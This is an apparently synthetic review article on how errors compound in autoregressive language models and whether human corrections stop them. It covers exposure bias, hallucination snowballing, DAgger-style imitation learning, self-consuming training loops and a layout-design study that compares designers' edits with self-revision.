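# Human correction of compounding errors in autoregressive generative models: evidence and open questions

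## How generated errors feed later errors, and what counts as a human correction

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the user's request and the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. This process is called autoregressive generation, and the model's input at each step, including its own earlier output, is called its context. The same process can produce program code, music or the layout of an app screen.

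The basic procedure has no step for revising earlier output. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, give an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. A buyer at an auction paid $2,000 more than three times a rival's bid of $160,000. The model set up the sum correctly but wrote a 4 instead of a 2 as the third digit of the result, making it 484,000 instead of 482,000. On the next line, it gave 484,000 as its final answer. It carried that figure over from its context without making a new miscalculation, which would have been the right thing to do if the figure had been correct.

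The same loop occurs on a larger scale when someone gives a whole draft back to the model and asks for a better one. In *Revision Matters* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote the code for app screens, and the layout from each round became part of the input to the next. This is self-revision when the model gets no outside information. *Revision Matters* describes an "echo chamber" in which later rounds mostly copy the round before, although the model could in principle escape the loop by rewriting everything. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed revision runs often returned to an earlier draft, character for character, even though a checking program had listed every remaining fault after each round.

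### Compounding and reinforcement

People say that errors "compound" when they mean either of two different things.

In the strict sense, error compounding is the multiplication of per-step probabilities. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The model is no less accurate at step 100 than at step 1, but it has had more chances to make a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state that this calculation assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects a mistake. They also point out that gains in per-step accuracy compound too. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance of 100 correct steps rises to about 90 percent.

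Error reinforcement is the stronger claim that an earlier error in the context makes further errors more likely than they would otherwise be. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-4 answered that it is not and offered the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. Yet in a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. It produced the false factorization because it was justifying a wrong answer it had already given. Across three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false supporting claims when shown them in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent.

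Those questions are likely to produce the effect, since each takes several steps to work out and the models nearly always answered yes or no in the first word. Errors became much rarer when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The models are also old. The example shows the mechanism clearly, but not how often it occurs in current systems.

Falling accuracy over a long run doesn't prove that earlier errors cause later ones either, because a long context can itself make a model less reliable. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the model's history to contain more or fewer errors. More errors in the history lowered later accuracy, an effect they call self-conditioning. The reasoning models they tested in the same way, which generate working before they answer, did not show this effect.

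The value of a correction depends on this distinction. In an invented example, a model errs on 1% of steps while its context is clean and on 10% once the context contains an error. If an error at step 10 of 100 is left in place, we should expect about nine more in the remaining 90 steps. If a person removes it, the rate returns to 1% until the next error. Under pure compounding, the same repair removes one error and doesn't change the error rate at other steps.

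### Exposure bias

The oldest explanation for why a model does worse after its own mistakes is exposure bias. In the standard form of training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of a text from the true tokens before it, even if it predicted some of those wrongly. In use, it predicts from its own earlier output. Once that output drifts away from the kind of text in the training collection, the model has to continue from contexts unlike those it was trained on. A driving program trained only to copy a good driver has the same problem when it first veers onto the edge of the road.

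Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with imitation learning exact in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. In theory, the total error can grow anywhere from linearly to quadratically with the length of the text. They measured close to quadratic growth on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared a model's continuations of real text with its continuations of text it had generated. Starting from real text improved the results very little, and the difference did not grow with the length of the opening passage. Even after a passage of shuffled words, the model went on to produce fairly good prose.

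Some of this disagreement probably comes from different ways of choosing tokens. He and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Arora and colleagues put the excess error from accumulation at 39 percent with that method, against 61 percent when the model always took the most probable token. The two groups also used different measures. He and colleagues relied largely on the overlap of wording with real text, while Arora and colleagues added up the distance from an approximately ideal model. Both groups studied open-ended prose, where an odd turn is much easier to recover from than a wrong subtotal in a calculation.

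Exposure bias also explains the prime-number case poorly, because a wrong answer followed by an argument for it is a familiar kind of text. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the training objective, which rewards continuations that are consistent with the preceding text. In their explanation, the model follows its context too closely, whereas exposure bias assumes the context is too unfamiliar for the model to follow. Either mechanism can cause later errors to reinforce earlier ones.

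### What a person can supply

A human correction is a change, an error report or advice that a person adds to the process while it runs. The intervention point is the step or round at which the correction enters. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, covers formats that range from a single score to written comments, marked error spans and small edits. Simpler formats are easier to collect but carry less information. For studying how errors grow, the format is less useful than how much of the repair the person does and how much is left to the model. The auction sum shows this range.

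| What the person does | In the auction sum | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the faulty part | Changes 484,000 to 482,000 | Continue from the corrected text |
| Locates the error | Marks the result of the sum as wrong | Find the right figure |
| Explains the error | Points out that the sum adds 4,000 where it should add 2,000 | Redo the addition |
| Gives advice | Asks for the multiplication and the addition on separate lines | Follow the advice and notice the slip |
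| Takes over for some steps | Writes the rest of the calculation, then hands back | Carry on from the person's text |

Many corrections fail at the step in the last column. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told models only which of their answers to four-option mathematics questions were wrong. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would correct a third of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 percent and Llama-3.1-405B only 17 percent, so an accurate error report can still do little good. Similarly, in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), which concerns an automatic adviser for programs that repair software, one group of failures came almost entirely from agents that could not carry out correct guidance.

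Replacement and takeover depend less on the model's ability to revise, but they can fail when the error has already spread. If a person corrects the auction sum but not the answer line beneath it, the context contains both 482,000 and 484,000, and the model may continue from either.

Many experiments involve no human participants. Researchers instead use a simulated user, a program that usually compares the output with a reference answer and reports the differences. This is called oracle feedback, and it is correct by construction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call this setting unrealistic because real users do not have the reference answer. Such experiments can still show how a model responds to good information, but not how often people would supply it.

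### Corrections for one run and corrections kept for training

A person who corrects 484,000 to 482,000 in the context changes what the model writes next but not the model itself, so the same question can produce the same error in a later run. If the developers store the correction and train on it, they change the model, and every later run uses the changed model.

The classic method for training a learner on its own mistakes is DAgger (dataset aggregation). As *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) explains, the learner acts first, and an expert then labels the situations its mistakes lead to. This directly addresses exposure bias because the learner trains on contexts that contain its own errors. Cen and colleagues do this without an outside expert. They keep the model's own text as context and train it to write the correct token where it had written a wrong one, using labels the model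 produces while it can see the reference answer. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes how developers of software agents have also begun to reuse people's interventions as demonstrations for further training, although the labels in its own experiments come from a rule-based stand-in for the supervisor.

Such training may well prevent errors in future runs, but that is a separate question from whether a correction stops errors from growing in the run where it occurs. A single study can mix the two effects. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained their layout model on designers' edits and then also gave it designers' edits during generation.

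### The comparison that would answer the question

An experiment that started the same model from the same flawed output in two sets of runs would show whether human correction or self-revision better prevents later errors. In one set, a person would correct the output at a fixed point and the model would continue from there. In the other, the model would revise the output itself at that same point. The person and the model would get the same number of rounds and the same information about the task, and the experimenter would count the later errors in each set.

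Each of these conditions matters. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models exact and complete reports of their remaining faults, with up to eight revisions each. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for the weakest model to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a smaller test where pairs of models revised the same drafts, the better reviser still led by 42 to 77 percentage points. A comparison that used different models for human correction and self-revision would therefore mostly measure differences between the models.

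Improvement from extra rounds can also be mistaken for the effect of feedback. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) controls for this with runs of three rounds without feedback. In those runs, the average score of Haiku 4.5, a small model, rose from 4 percent to 8 percent. With feedback from model graders, it rose to 45 percent. GPT-6 Sol's final scores were 92 percent without feedback and 93 percent with it, leaving almost no room for any corrector to improve them.

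Equal information is the hardest condition to meet. On *RefineBench* (2025), a test of how well models refine their answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5 to 31.3 when it revised its own work over five turns. When it was also given the grading criteria, it reached 75.8 in the same number of turns, without any human judgment. If a person in an experiment knows what the graders want and the model does not, the person will look like an excellent corrector largely because of that extra information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) raised a related complaint about early reports of successful self-correction, some of which had used the correct answers to guide the revision.

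A correction is itself information, so the human's and the model's messages cannot contain equal information in every respect unless the person contributes nothing. One workable definition of equal information is equal access, in which the person and the model see the same task, sources and draft, and neither sees the answer. Any advantage then comes from the person's judgment and general knowledge. A stricter definition holds the content of the message fixed and varies only its source or presentation. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) does part of this for machine translation, keeping the score, main criticism and recommendation the same while varying the wording and amount of detail.

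Studies of human correction should also include runs in which nobody intervenes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by software agents working on websites and desktop programs, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. If a person had stepped in each time, many of the recoveries that followed would have happened anyway.

Few studies meet these conditions. Tao and colleagues come close. They had people and models answer the same questions and then revise their answers without new information. On the mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent, while the models' accuracy barely changed. When the task was to guess the star rating behind a film review, people's error fell by 18 percent and every model's error grew, though part of that growth came from a prompt that encouraged disagreement. Even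 so, the average person's revised ratings were less accurate than the first attempts of four of the five models. The experiment also ends with the revised answer. Because no model continues from a person's correction, the experiment compares how well people and models revise but doesn't test whether a human correction keeps later errors from growing. Li and colleagues did have the model continue from designers' edits, but those edits were steps toward the same designs used as the reference, so they carried information about the target that self-revision never had.

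## What theory predicts about outside corrections

Simple mathematical models predict how outside correction should compare with self-revision. Most predict that outside correction can stop errors from growing, but each prediction depends heavily on the kind of corrector the model assumes.

### Constant accuracy

Under pure compounding, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. The success rate therefore falls to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which Sinha and colleagues call the horizon length. A run has an even chance of being fully correct at about 69 steps with p = 0.99 and about 693 with p = 0.999. For 90 percent of runs to be fully correct, they can be only about 10 steps long with p = 0.99 and about 105 with p = 0.999.

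*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes a setup in which a checker reviews every step before the model continues, and the model regenerates a rejected step until the checker accepts it. If the checker is never wrong, the run contains no errors, and its expected cost, measured in model calls, is n(1 + v)/(1 − ε), where n is the number of steps, ε the error rate and v the cost of one check relative to one model call. For 100 steps with a 1 percent error rate, the total is about 202 calls if a check costs the same as a model call, and about 5,150 if a person does the checking and each check costs as much as 50 calls.

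An imperfect checker also helps, as long as it is more likely to accept a right step than a wrong one. A checker that accepts 20 percent of wrong steps and rejects 10 percent of right ones would lower the error rate from 1 percent to about 0.22 percent. False alarms do no lasting damage because the model makes another independent attempt. But when a person edits the text directly, a bad edit stays in the context.

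Real models break the assumptions behind p^t, because they sometimes correct their own mistakes and their accuracy isn't constant. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Self-conditioning accounts for part of that decline.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk of error, while the surrounding grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If a 1,000-token text has 20 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the whole text has an 82 percent chance of being correct. If every token had a 1 percent chance of error, that would fall to 0.004 percent. On this view, a person who checks only the key tokens gets most of the benefit of checking everything, if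 they can identify them.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes wrong answers on long, repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism, which add up until they cross a threshold. Its two-parameter formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of such tasks, with some deviations. If these inaccuracies cause most of the errors, accuracy can fall as tasks get longer even when no earlier mistake has misled the model. Correcting one wrong token would then do little to improve the tokens after it.

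### A run that is either clean or contaminated

The hypothetical model that errs on 1 percent of steps in a clean context and 10 percent in a contaminated one can illustrate how much a reset helps. Its rates do not come from any experiment. Each run starts with a clean context, which the first error contaminates. The context then stays contaminated until an outside correction removes every trace of the error.

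Over 100 steps with no reset, we should expect about 4.3 errors. A single reset at either step 10 or step 90 lowers this to 3.8. A single reset at step 50 lowers it to 2.9, and resets every 20 steps lower it to 1.8. More frequent resets can't bring the figure below 1, because the model errs on 1 percent of steps even when its context is always clean.

The middle wins because a reset needs both something to repair and time for the repair to pay off. The number of errors saved by a reset at step k is

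9 × (1 − 0.99^k) × (1 − 0.99^(100−k)).

The first bracket is the chance that the run already contains an error, and the second grows with the number of steps left. A correction at step 10 can benefit the 90 remaining steps, but there is only a 10 percent chance that the run contains an error by then. That chance rises to 60 percent by step 90, when only ten steps can still benefit.

This symmetry disappears when the correction also gives the model information about the goal. A designer who moves one button may show the model which style the client wants, which helps on every later step, even if the run was clean. Suppose the correction resets the run and also lowers the clean error rate from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The expected total is then 1.1 errors with a correction at step 10, 1.8 at step 50 and 3.7 at step 90. If early corrections work best in an experiment, the reason may therefore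 be the information they give about the goal, which the model could also have received in the original request.

A real reviewer will sometimes make things worse. Suppose a review repairs a contaminated run with probability q and spoils a clean one with probability r. If the run is contaminated with probability c, the review helps only when cq exceeds (1 − c)r. The last column of the table shows what share of contaminated runs a reviewer must repair to offset spoiling 10 percent of clean ones.

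| Step of the correction | Chance that the run is contaminated | Errors expected with a perfect reset | Errors expected if it also conveys the goal | Repair rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3.8 | 1.1 | 95% |
| 50 | 39% | 2.9 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 90 | 60% | 3.8 | 3.7 | 7% |

A reviewer who repairs 80 percent of contaminated runs and spoils 10 percent of clean ones would do slight harm at step 10. That reviewer would do the most good around step 56, a little later than a perfect reviewer would.

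Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the same rule for whole answers. For a revision to raise accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects must exceed the share of right answers it spoils, multiplied by the initial ratio of right to wrong answers. This ratio is 3 when 75 percent of answers are right and 19 when 95 percent are. At 95 percent, a reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if they fix every wrong one.

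The effect of self-revision depends heavily on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers with no new information. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems and made 19 percent of its right ones wrong. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, working on yes-or-no reading questions, also fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers and made only 5 percent of its right ones wrong. The small model's accuracy rose 25.5 points, while the large one's fell 1.1, because the small model started with only 17 percent of its answers right and the large one with 89 percent. The same applies when a person reviews a model's work. The better the model is, the more the result depends on not changing right answers to wrong ones.

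### Why extra rounds of self-revision level off

Repeated revision doesn't escape this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) considers a model that sees only its latest answer to a question in each round. If a right answer stays right with probability a and a wrong one becomes right with probability b, the chance of a right answer after a round is (a − b) times the chance before it, plus b. Over many rounds, this chance settles at b/(1 − a + b), whatever its starting value.

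With Zhang's average rates in that formula, Llama-3.1-8B would level off at about 65 percent on the arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.1-70B would fall towards about 87 percent on the reading questions. These figures are rough because the averages don't account for large differences in difficulty between questions. The limit depends only on how often a revision repairs a wrong answer and how often it damages a right one, so more rounds can't replace a better corrector. A person can raise the limit only by repairing more of the wrong answers or damaging fewer of the right ones.

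Some ways around the ceiling don't require a person. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and an open model from Mistral the same 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solution. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Llama's fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent, because reading Mistral's solutions led it to change 114 right answers to wrong ones and correct only 32 wrong ones. Outside advice therefore helps only if its source is right where the model is wrong, or if the model can tell good advice from bad.

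The clean-or-contaminated illustration also assumes that a contaminated run never recovers by itself. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a method for checking a model's reasoning as it runs, allows for recovery in a similar two-state model. It finds that outside checks always help if they never flag a correct step, even if they miss some errors. They also help on long tasks if the model can't recover by itself. Between these cases, whether they help depends on the rates. If a contaminated run in the illustration had a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step, the chance of contamination would level off at about 9 percent instead of reaching 63 percent by step 100. To do more good than harm, a reviewer would then have to be about ten times as likely to repair a contaminated run as to spoil a clean one, however late they stepped in.

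Frequent checks do best in these models if they are accurate and take no time or effort. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) offers some practical support for this. Checks after every hand-off between agents cut the share of false statements that survived from 60.7 to 16.2 percent, while a single check at the end, with no later agent to act on what it found, left it at 58.4 percent. But checks by a person take time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a user who looks at the output and, if something seems wrong, inspects the steps one by one to find the first faulty one, fixes it and has the agent redo the rest. Its algorithm works back from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that take the least of the user's time. If checks are too far apart, the user spends less time looking at output but has more steps to search and redo when something goes wrong.

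### Experts who correct a learner's own mistakes

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. Text generation is a special case in which each action is the next token. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if a program trained only on the expert's demonstrations picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, its extra loss relative to the expert over T steps can grow with the square of T. In the standard form of the bound, the extra loss is at most εT² when the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin, because it takes the program into situations it wasn't trained on.

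The quadratic growth can really happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the number of mistakes. For 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, whereas there would be one if mistakes did not spread from one step to the next.

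Their remedy is DAgger, which starts with ordinary training on the expert's demonstrations. In each later round, the expert labels every situation the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting programs has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best available program on the situations the learners visited.

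The quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on, so it measures how hard a mistake is to recover from. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of its square. If one mistake can ruin everything after it, u is about as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For example, a person can correct a wrong subtotal before anyone uses it, but can't restore a file after a software agent has deleted the only copy.

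DAgger's theorem requires an expert to label every situation the learner visits. Robot systems built on DAgger relax this by letting a person step in only at some moments. The expert need not be perfect, but the theorem bounds only how much worse the learner performs than the expert, so it guarantees little if the expert performs badly. It applies to runs made after the learner has trained on the labels. But u also matters within a single run, because it limits how much a person could improve the result by taking over one step earlier.

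When the expert is a language model, it may not be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's partly written solutions. When the student had gone wrong, the teacher often failed on problems it could otherwise solve, and up to half of its failed continuations ended in the student's own wrong answer. The teacher could still identify the errors, so the paper's method has the teacher, which also sees the reference answer, point out the mistakes and leaves the rewriting to the student. The same teacher's takeover and error report can therefore have quite different value. People may be less prone to follow a wrong solution, but if they do follow it, u is large and DAgger's guarantee is weak.

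### How much interaction is worth

The contrast between εT² and uTε was long the main theoretical argument for interactive experts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened that argument by analysing plain copying trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models already use. For a given number of demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If only the final outcome counts, the shortfall need not grow at all. Under the same conditions, no interactive method does better in every case.

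This is consistent with the earlier bound, because Ross and Bagnell started from a given error rate per step and Foster and colleagues from a given number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues then bounded the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. Their result requires a learner that can represent the expert exactly and that shares its parameters across steps, as language models do. In their tests, longer tasks did not increase the loss on a simulated walker or an Atari game, but they did in a small language task about closing brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this increase to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

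Foster and colleagues also constructed problems in which interaction helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but the second move can repair a bad first one. A learner restricted to demonstrations has to master the first move, whereas one that can ask the expert only has to learn the repair. In another, seeing which action the expert chooses is not enough, and the learner benefits from being told how bad each alternative would be. This is more like a person explaining how serious an error is than silently fixing it. The problems are artificial, as Foster and colleagues acknowledge, but both have only two steps, so the benefit of a corrector in them comes from what the learner needs to know rather than from task length.

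If the learner can't represent the expert, errors grow with sequence length again. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that, for any training objective that adds up errors token by token, the trained model can do worse than the best available model by a factor proportional to sequence length. This includes the objectives that interactive methods use, so having an expert label the learner's own mistakes doesn't remove the problem. Other methods can avoid the growth in principle, but they require too much computation to be practical.

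Interaction has a much clearer advantage when the expert is unreliable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action at each step is replaced, with a fixed probability, by one from a noise distribution. The number of examples needed to learn from recorded demonstrations then grows exponentially with the length of the task. If 5 percent of steps are corrupted, for instance, only 0.6 percent of 100-step demonstrations contain no corrupted step. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can query the same noisy expert in the situations it reaches itself. The learner's actions then determine what happens next, so the expert's errors don't disrupt the steps that follow.

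This is encouraging for human correction, because people also make mistakes. But the general result assumes that the rate and distribution of the expert's errors are known. When they aren't, the proof requires that the expert would act deterministically if it made no errors, and that the errors are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one wrong action. A person who keeps making the same wrong correction violates the last condition.

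The expert may not need to correct new attempts as the learner changes, either. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) generated the student's attempts once, before training, and reused them throughout. This worked better than collecting new attempts during training when the teacher and student started out very different. If this result also held for human correctors, who are slow and expensive, it would save considerable time and money.

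### Models retrained on their own output

Errors can also pass from one version of a model to the next. If developers train a model on its predecessor's output, the new model learns to imitate the predecessor's mistakes. After enough generations of this self-consuming loop, the output can lose variety and quality, a failure called model collapse.

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, asked what happens if something corrects the generated data before each round of training. In their theory, the corrector mixes the current model's distribution p with p*, the distribution of the best model of its kind:

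(p + γp*)/(1 + γ).

The number γ is the strength of the correction. At γ = 0 the correction has no effect, and at γ = 1 half of the mixture comes from the best model. Without correction, the bound on the distance from the best model's parameters shrinks by a factor ρ in each generation, apart from an error term due to limited data and imperfect training. With correction, the factor becomes ρ/(1 + γ). If ρ is 0.8, then after ten generations the bound falls to about 11 percent of the initial distance without correction and about 0.01 percent with γ = 1, leaving out the error term. The corrected loop is "exponentially more stable" in the sense that this advantage grows by a factor of 1 + γ with each generation.

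The theorem requires the first model to be close to the best one already and the share of generated data to stay below a limit, which a very strong corrector can at most double. It also assumes that the corrector has access to the best model's distribution, and even with that access the error term remains. Nobody has such access in practice, and anyone who did could use the best model directly.

The researchers therefore also tested an imperfect corrector, on a model that generates human movements from written descriptions. A physics simulator replaced each generated movement with the closest one that a simulated body could carry out, so that feet no longer passed through the floor. They call this self-correction, but the simulator supplies knowledge of physics from outside the model. With only 64 real movements and an equal number of generated ones, the uncorrected loop collapsed over 50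 generations, while the corrected loop stayed stable and performed about as well as a model trained on the real movements alone. The theorem assumes a corrector that knows the ideal output, but here a partial check on physical plausibility was enough. Gillman and colleagues used a simulator because they considered fixing the data by hand impractical at scale, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do in its place.

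## The layout-design experiment: designers' edits against self-revision

*Revision Matters* is the most direct comparison of human edits with self-revision over several rounds. Li and colleagues trained models to improve rough layouts of app screens. When a model had only its own earlier versions to work from, its layouts did not improve from round to round. When it also received a designer's partly finished version at the start, its layouts came much closer to the designers' final ones. Li and colleagues conclude that early human guidance is critical, but their results support only the narrower claim that a model produces a better layout when a designer has already done part of the work.

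### Recording designers at work

The data collection follows an earlier project by some of the same researchers. In *Leveraging Human Revisions for Improving Text-to-Layout Models*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked four professional designers to repair layouts from PLay, a model that generates app screens from short descriptions such as "a login screen". PLay was trained on early Android apps, so its layouts looked dated as well as untidy. The designers worked in Figma, a design program, where they could move, resize, add and delete elements or change their type. A plugin recorded every operation.

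Xie and colleagues collected 836 revised layouts this way. Designers typically spent about eight minutes on a layout, and each session's log contained an average of 889 edits. The researchers then trained a second model to predict how far an unfinished layout was from the designer's final version, and used its predictions as the reward to train PLay further. By their main measure, this worked about as well as training PLay on the final layouts.

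Li and colleagues used the same procedure, again with four designers, to build RARE+, a dataset about five times as large. It has 5,500 training examples and 742 test examples. Each example contains a description of the screen, PLay's initial layout and the versions the designer made on the way to the final layout. Every version exists both as a screenshot and as design code, which a language model can read and write as text.

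### Scoring layouts with FID

A login screen has no single right layout, so the researchers could not count errors as they might in arithmetic. They used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which measures how much one set of images differs from another. An image-recognition network turns each image into a long list of numbers describing its visual features. FID then compares the two sets by the averages of those numbers and by how the numbers vary together:

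FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature lists of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same averages and covariances score 0, so lower is better. In this experiment, the two sets are the generated layouts and the designers' final layouts.

FID scores a whole set of images, so it doesn't measure the quality of any single layout. A model could score well with attractive screens that don't fit their descriptions. It could also score badly with good screens that all look alike, because the designers' layouts vary more.

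The score also depends on how many images each set contains, so scores are hard to compare between studies. Xie and colleagues held out only 191 layouts for evaluation. Even the designers' own work scored far from perfect, at 63.1, when they compared one batch of finished designer layouts with another. PLay scored 76.6 before the extra training and 68.8 after it, compared with 68.9 for simple training on the final layouts. Li and colleagues used 512 images per set and report a score of about 6 for human performance.

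The score of 6 is biased in the designers' favor because it compares the end of each designer's session with the final layouts from the same sessions. A different designer, starting from the same PLay layouts, would probably make other choices and score worse. A model's score of 10 therefore means that its layouts are close to these designers' own solutions, not that it is nearly as good as a designer.

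The designers' progress towards their final layouts was also uneven. PLay's initial layouts scored 47.2. A quarter of the way through the sessions, the score had risen to 63.3, meaning the layouts were further from the final ones than at the start. It then fell to 37.8 at the halfway point, 21.2 at three quarters and 6.5 at the end. Designers often add several elements to see how they look, keep a few and undo the rest, so a version captured partway through can look worse than the layout it is meant to improve.

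### Four ways to train on the edits

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Gemini 1.5, Google's general-purpose model, in four ways:

- The direct model turns one layout into the final layout.
- The hop model turns one version from a designer's session into a later version from the same session.
- The single-revision model receives the initial layout and one of the designer's later versions, and produces the final layout.
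- The multi-revision model receives the initial layout and up to 20 of the designer's later versions, and produces the final layout.

The paper's main result is an improvement from about 30 to about 10, but several changes contributed to it. PLay scored 31.8 after training on RARE+. The direct model, trained only on initial and final layouts, scored 24.8, so the switch to Gemini accounts for 7 points. The multi-revision model, trained on designers' intermediate versions, scored 23.2 when given none of them at test time, only 1.6 points better than the direct model. It scored 10.5 when given several of the designer's versions for each test layout. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the designers supplied during generation, and very little from training on their edits.

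### Three rounds of revision

To test self-revision, Li and colleagues fed each model's output back to it for three rounds. In round 1, the multi-revision model received a second copy of the initial layout in place of a designer's versions. In later rounds, it received its own earlier outputs. They then repeated the run, but in round 1 they gave the model a version from the designer's session. After that, it revised its own work as before.

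They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The model always picks the most probable token at temperature 0 and picks less probable ones much more often at temperature 2.

| Input to the multi-revision model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own versions, temperature 0 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Its own versions, temperature 1 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 23.3 |
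| Its own versions, temperature 2 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 19.0 |
| One designer's version in round 1, then its own | 17.1 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Several designer's versions in round 1 | 10.5 | not run | not run |

One designer's version lowered the score by 6.1 points relative to self-revision in round 1. This advantage narrowed slightly, to 5.9 points in round 2 and 5.6 in round 3. If the designer's version had stopped errors from growing, the advantage should have widened with each round.

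Self-revision did not make the layouts much worse, so a person had little growth in errors to stop. The score rose by 0.7 points over two rounds of self-revision, compared with 1.2 points after the designer's version. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, but those in the earlier study ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points, so changes of about a point may well be noise. Three rounds also give errors little chance to accumulate.

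The designer's version changed the run's starting point but had no visible effect on what happened afterwards. This is still useful to anyone who wants a better layout, but it doesn't show that human correction interrupts error reinforcement.

### Does copying explain the flat scores?

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to an echo chamber. In round 1, only 0.5 percent of the multi-revision model's layouts had exactly the same code as the input, but by round 3, 81.3 percent were identical to the model's previous version. The other models behaved similarly.

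| Model | Identical to previous version, round 2 | Identical to previous version, round 3 | Change in FID, round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.1% | 91.0% | −0.6 |
| Hop, two variants | 41.0% and 44.5% | 72.0% and 77.9% | −0.2 and −0.6 |
| Single-revision | 76.3% | 93.4% | −0.1 |
| Multi-revision, temperature 0 | 64.6% | 81.3% | +0.7 |
| Multi-revision, temperature 1 | 57.0% | 71.6% | +0.9 |
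| Multi-revision, temperature 2 | 24.0% | 26.4% | +0.6 |

Copying limits what further rounds can achieve, because a model that returns its input unchanged can't improve it. But copying doesn't appear to be the main obstacle, since the models that copied less didn't improve more. At temperature 2, the multi-revision model changed nearly three quarters of its layouts in round 3, and its score still got slightly worse.

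Jiang and colleagues found a similar split in text revision. In runs where Llama 3.1 8B had started repeating itself, they deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, leaving only the current draft and an exact report of its faults. The share of runs that stopped repeating in the next round rose by 42 percentage points, but the share that eventually succeeded rose by only 11 points.

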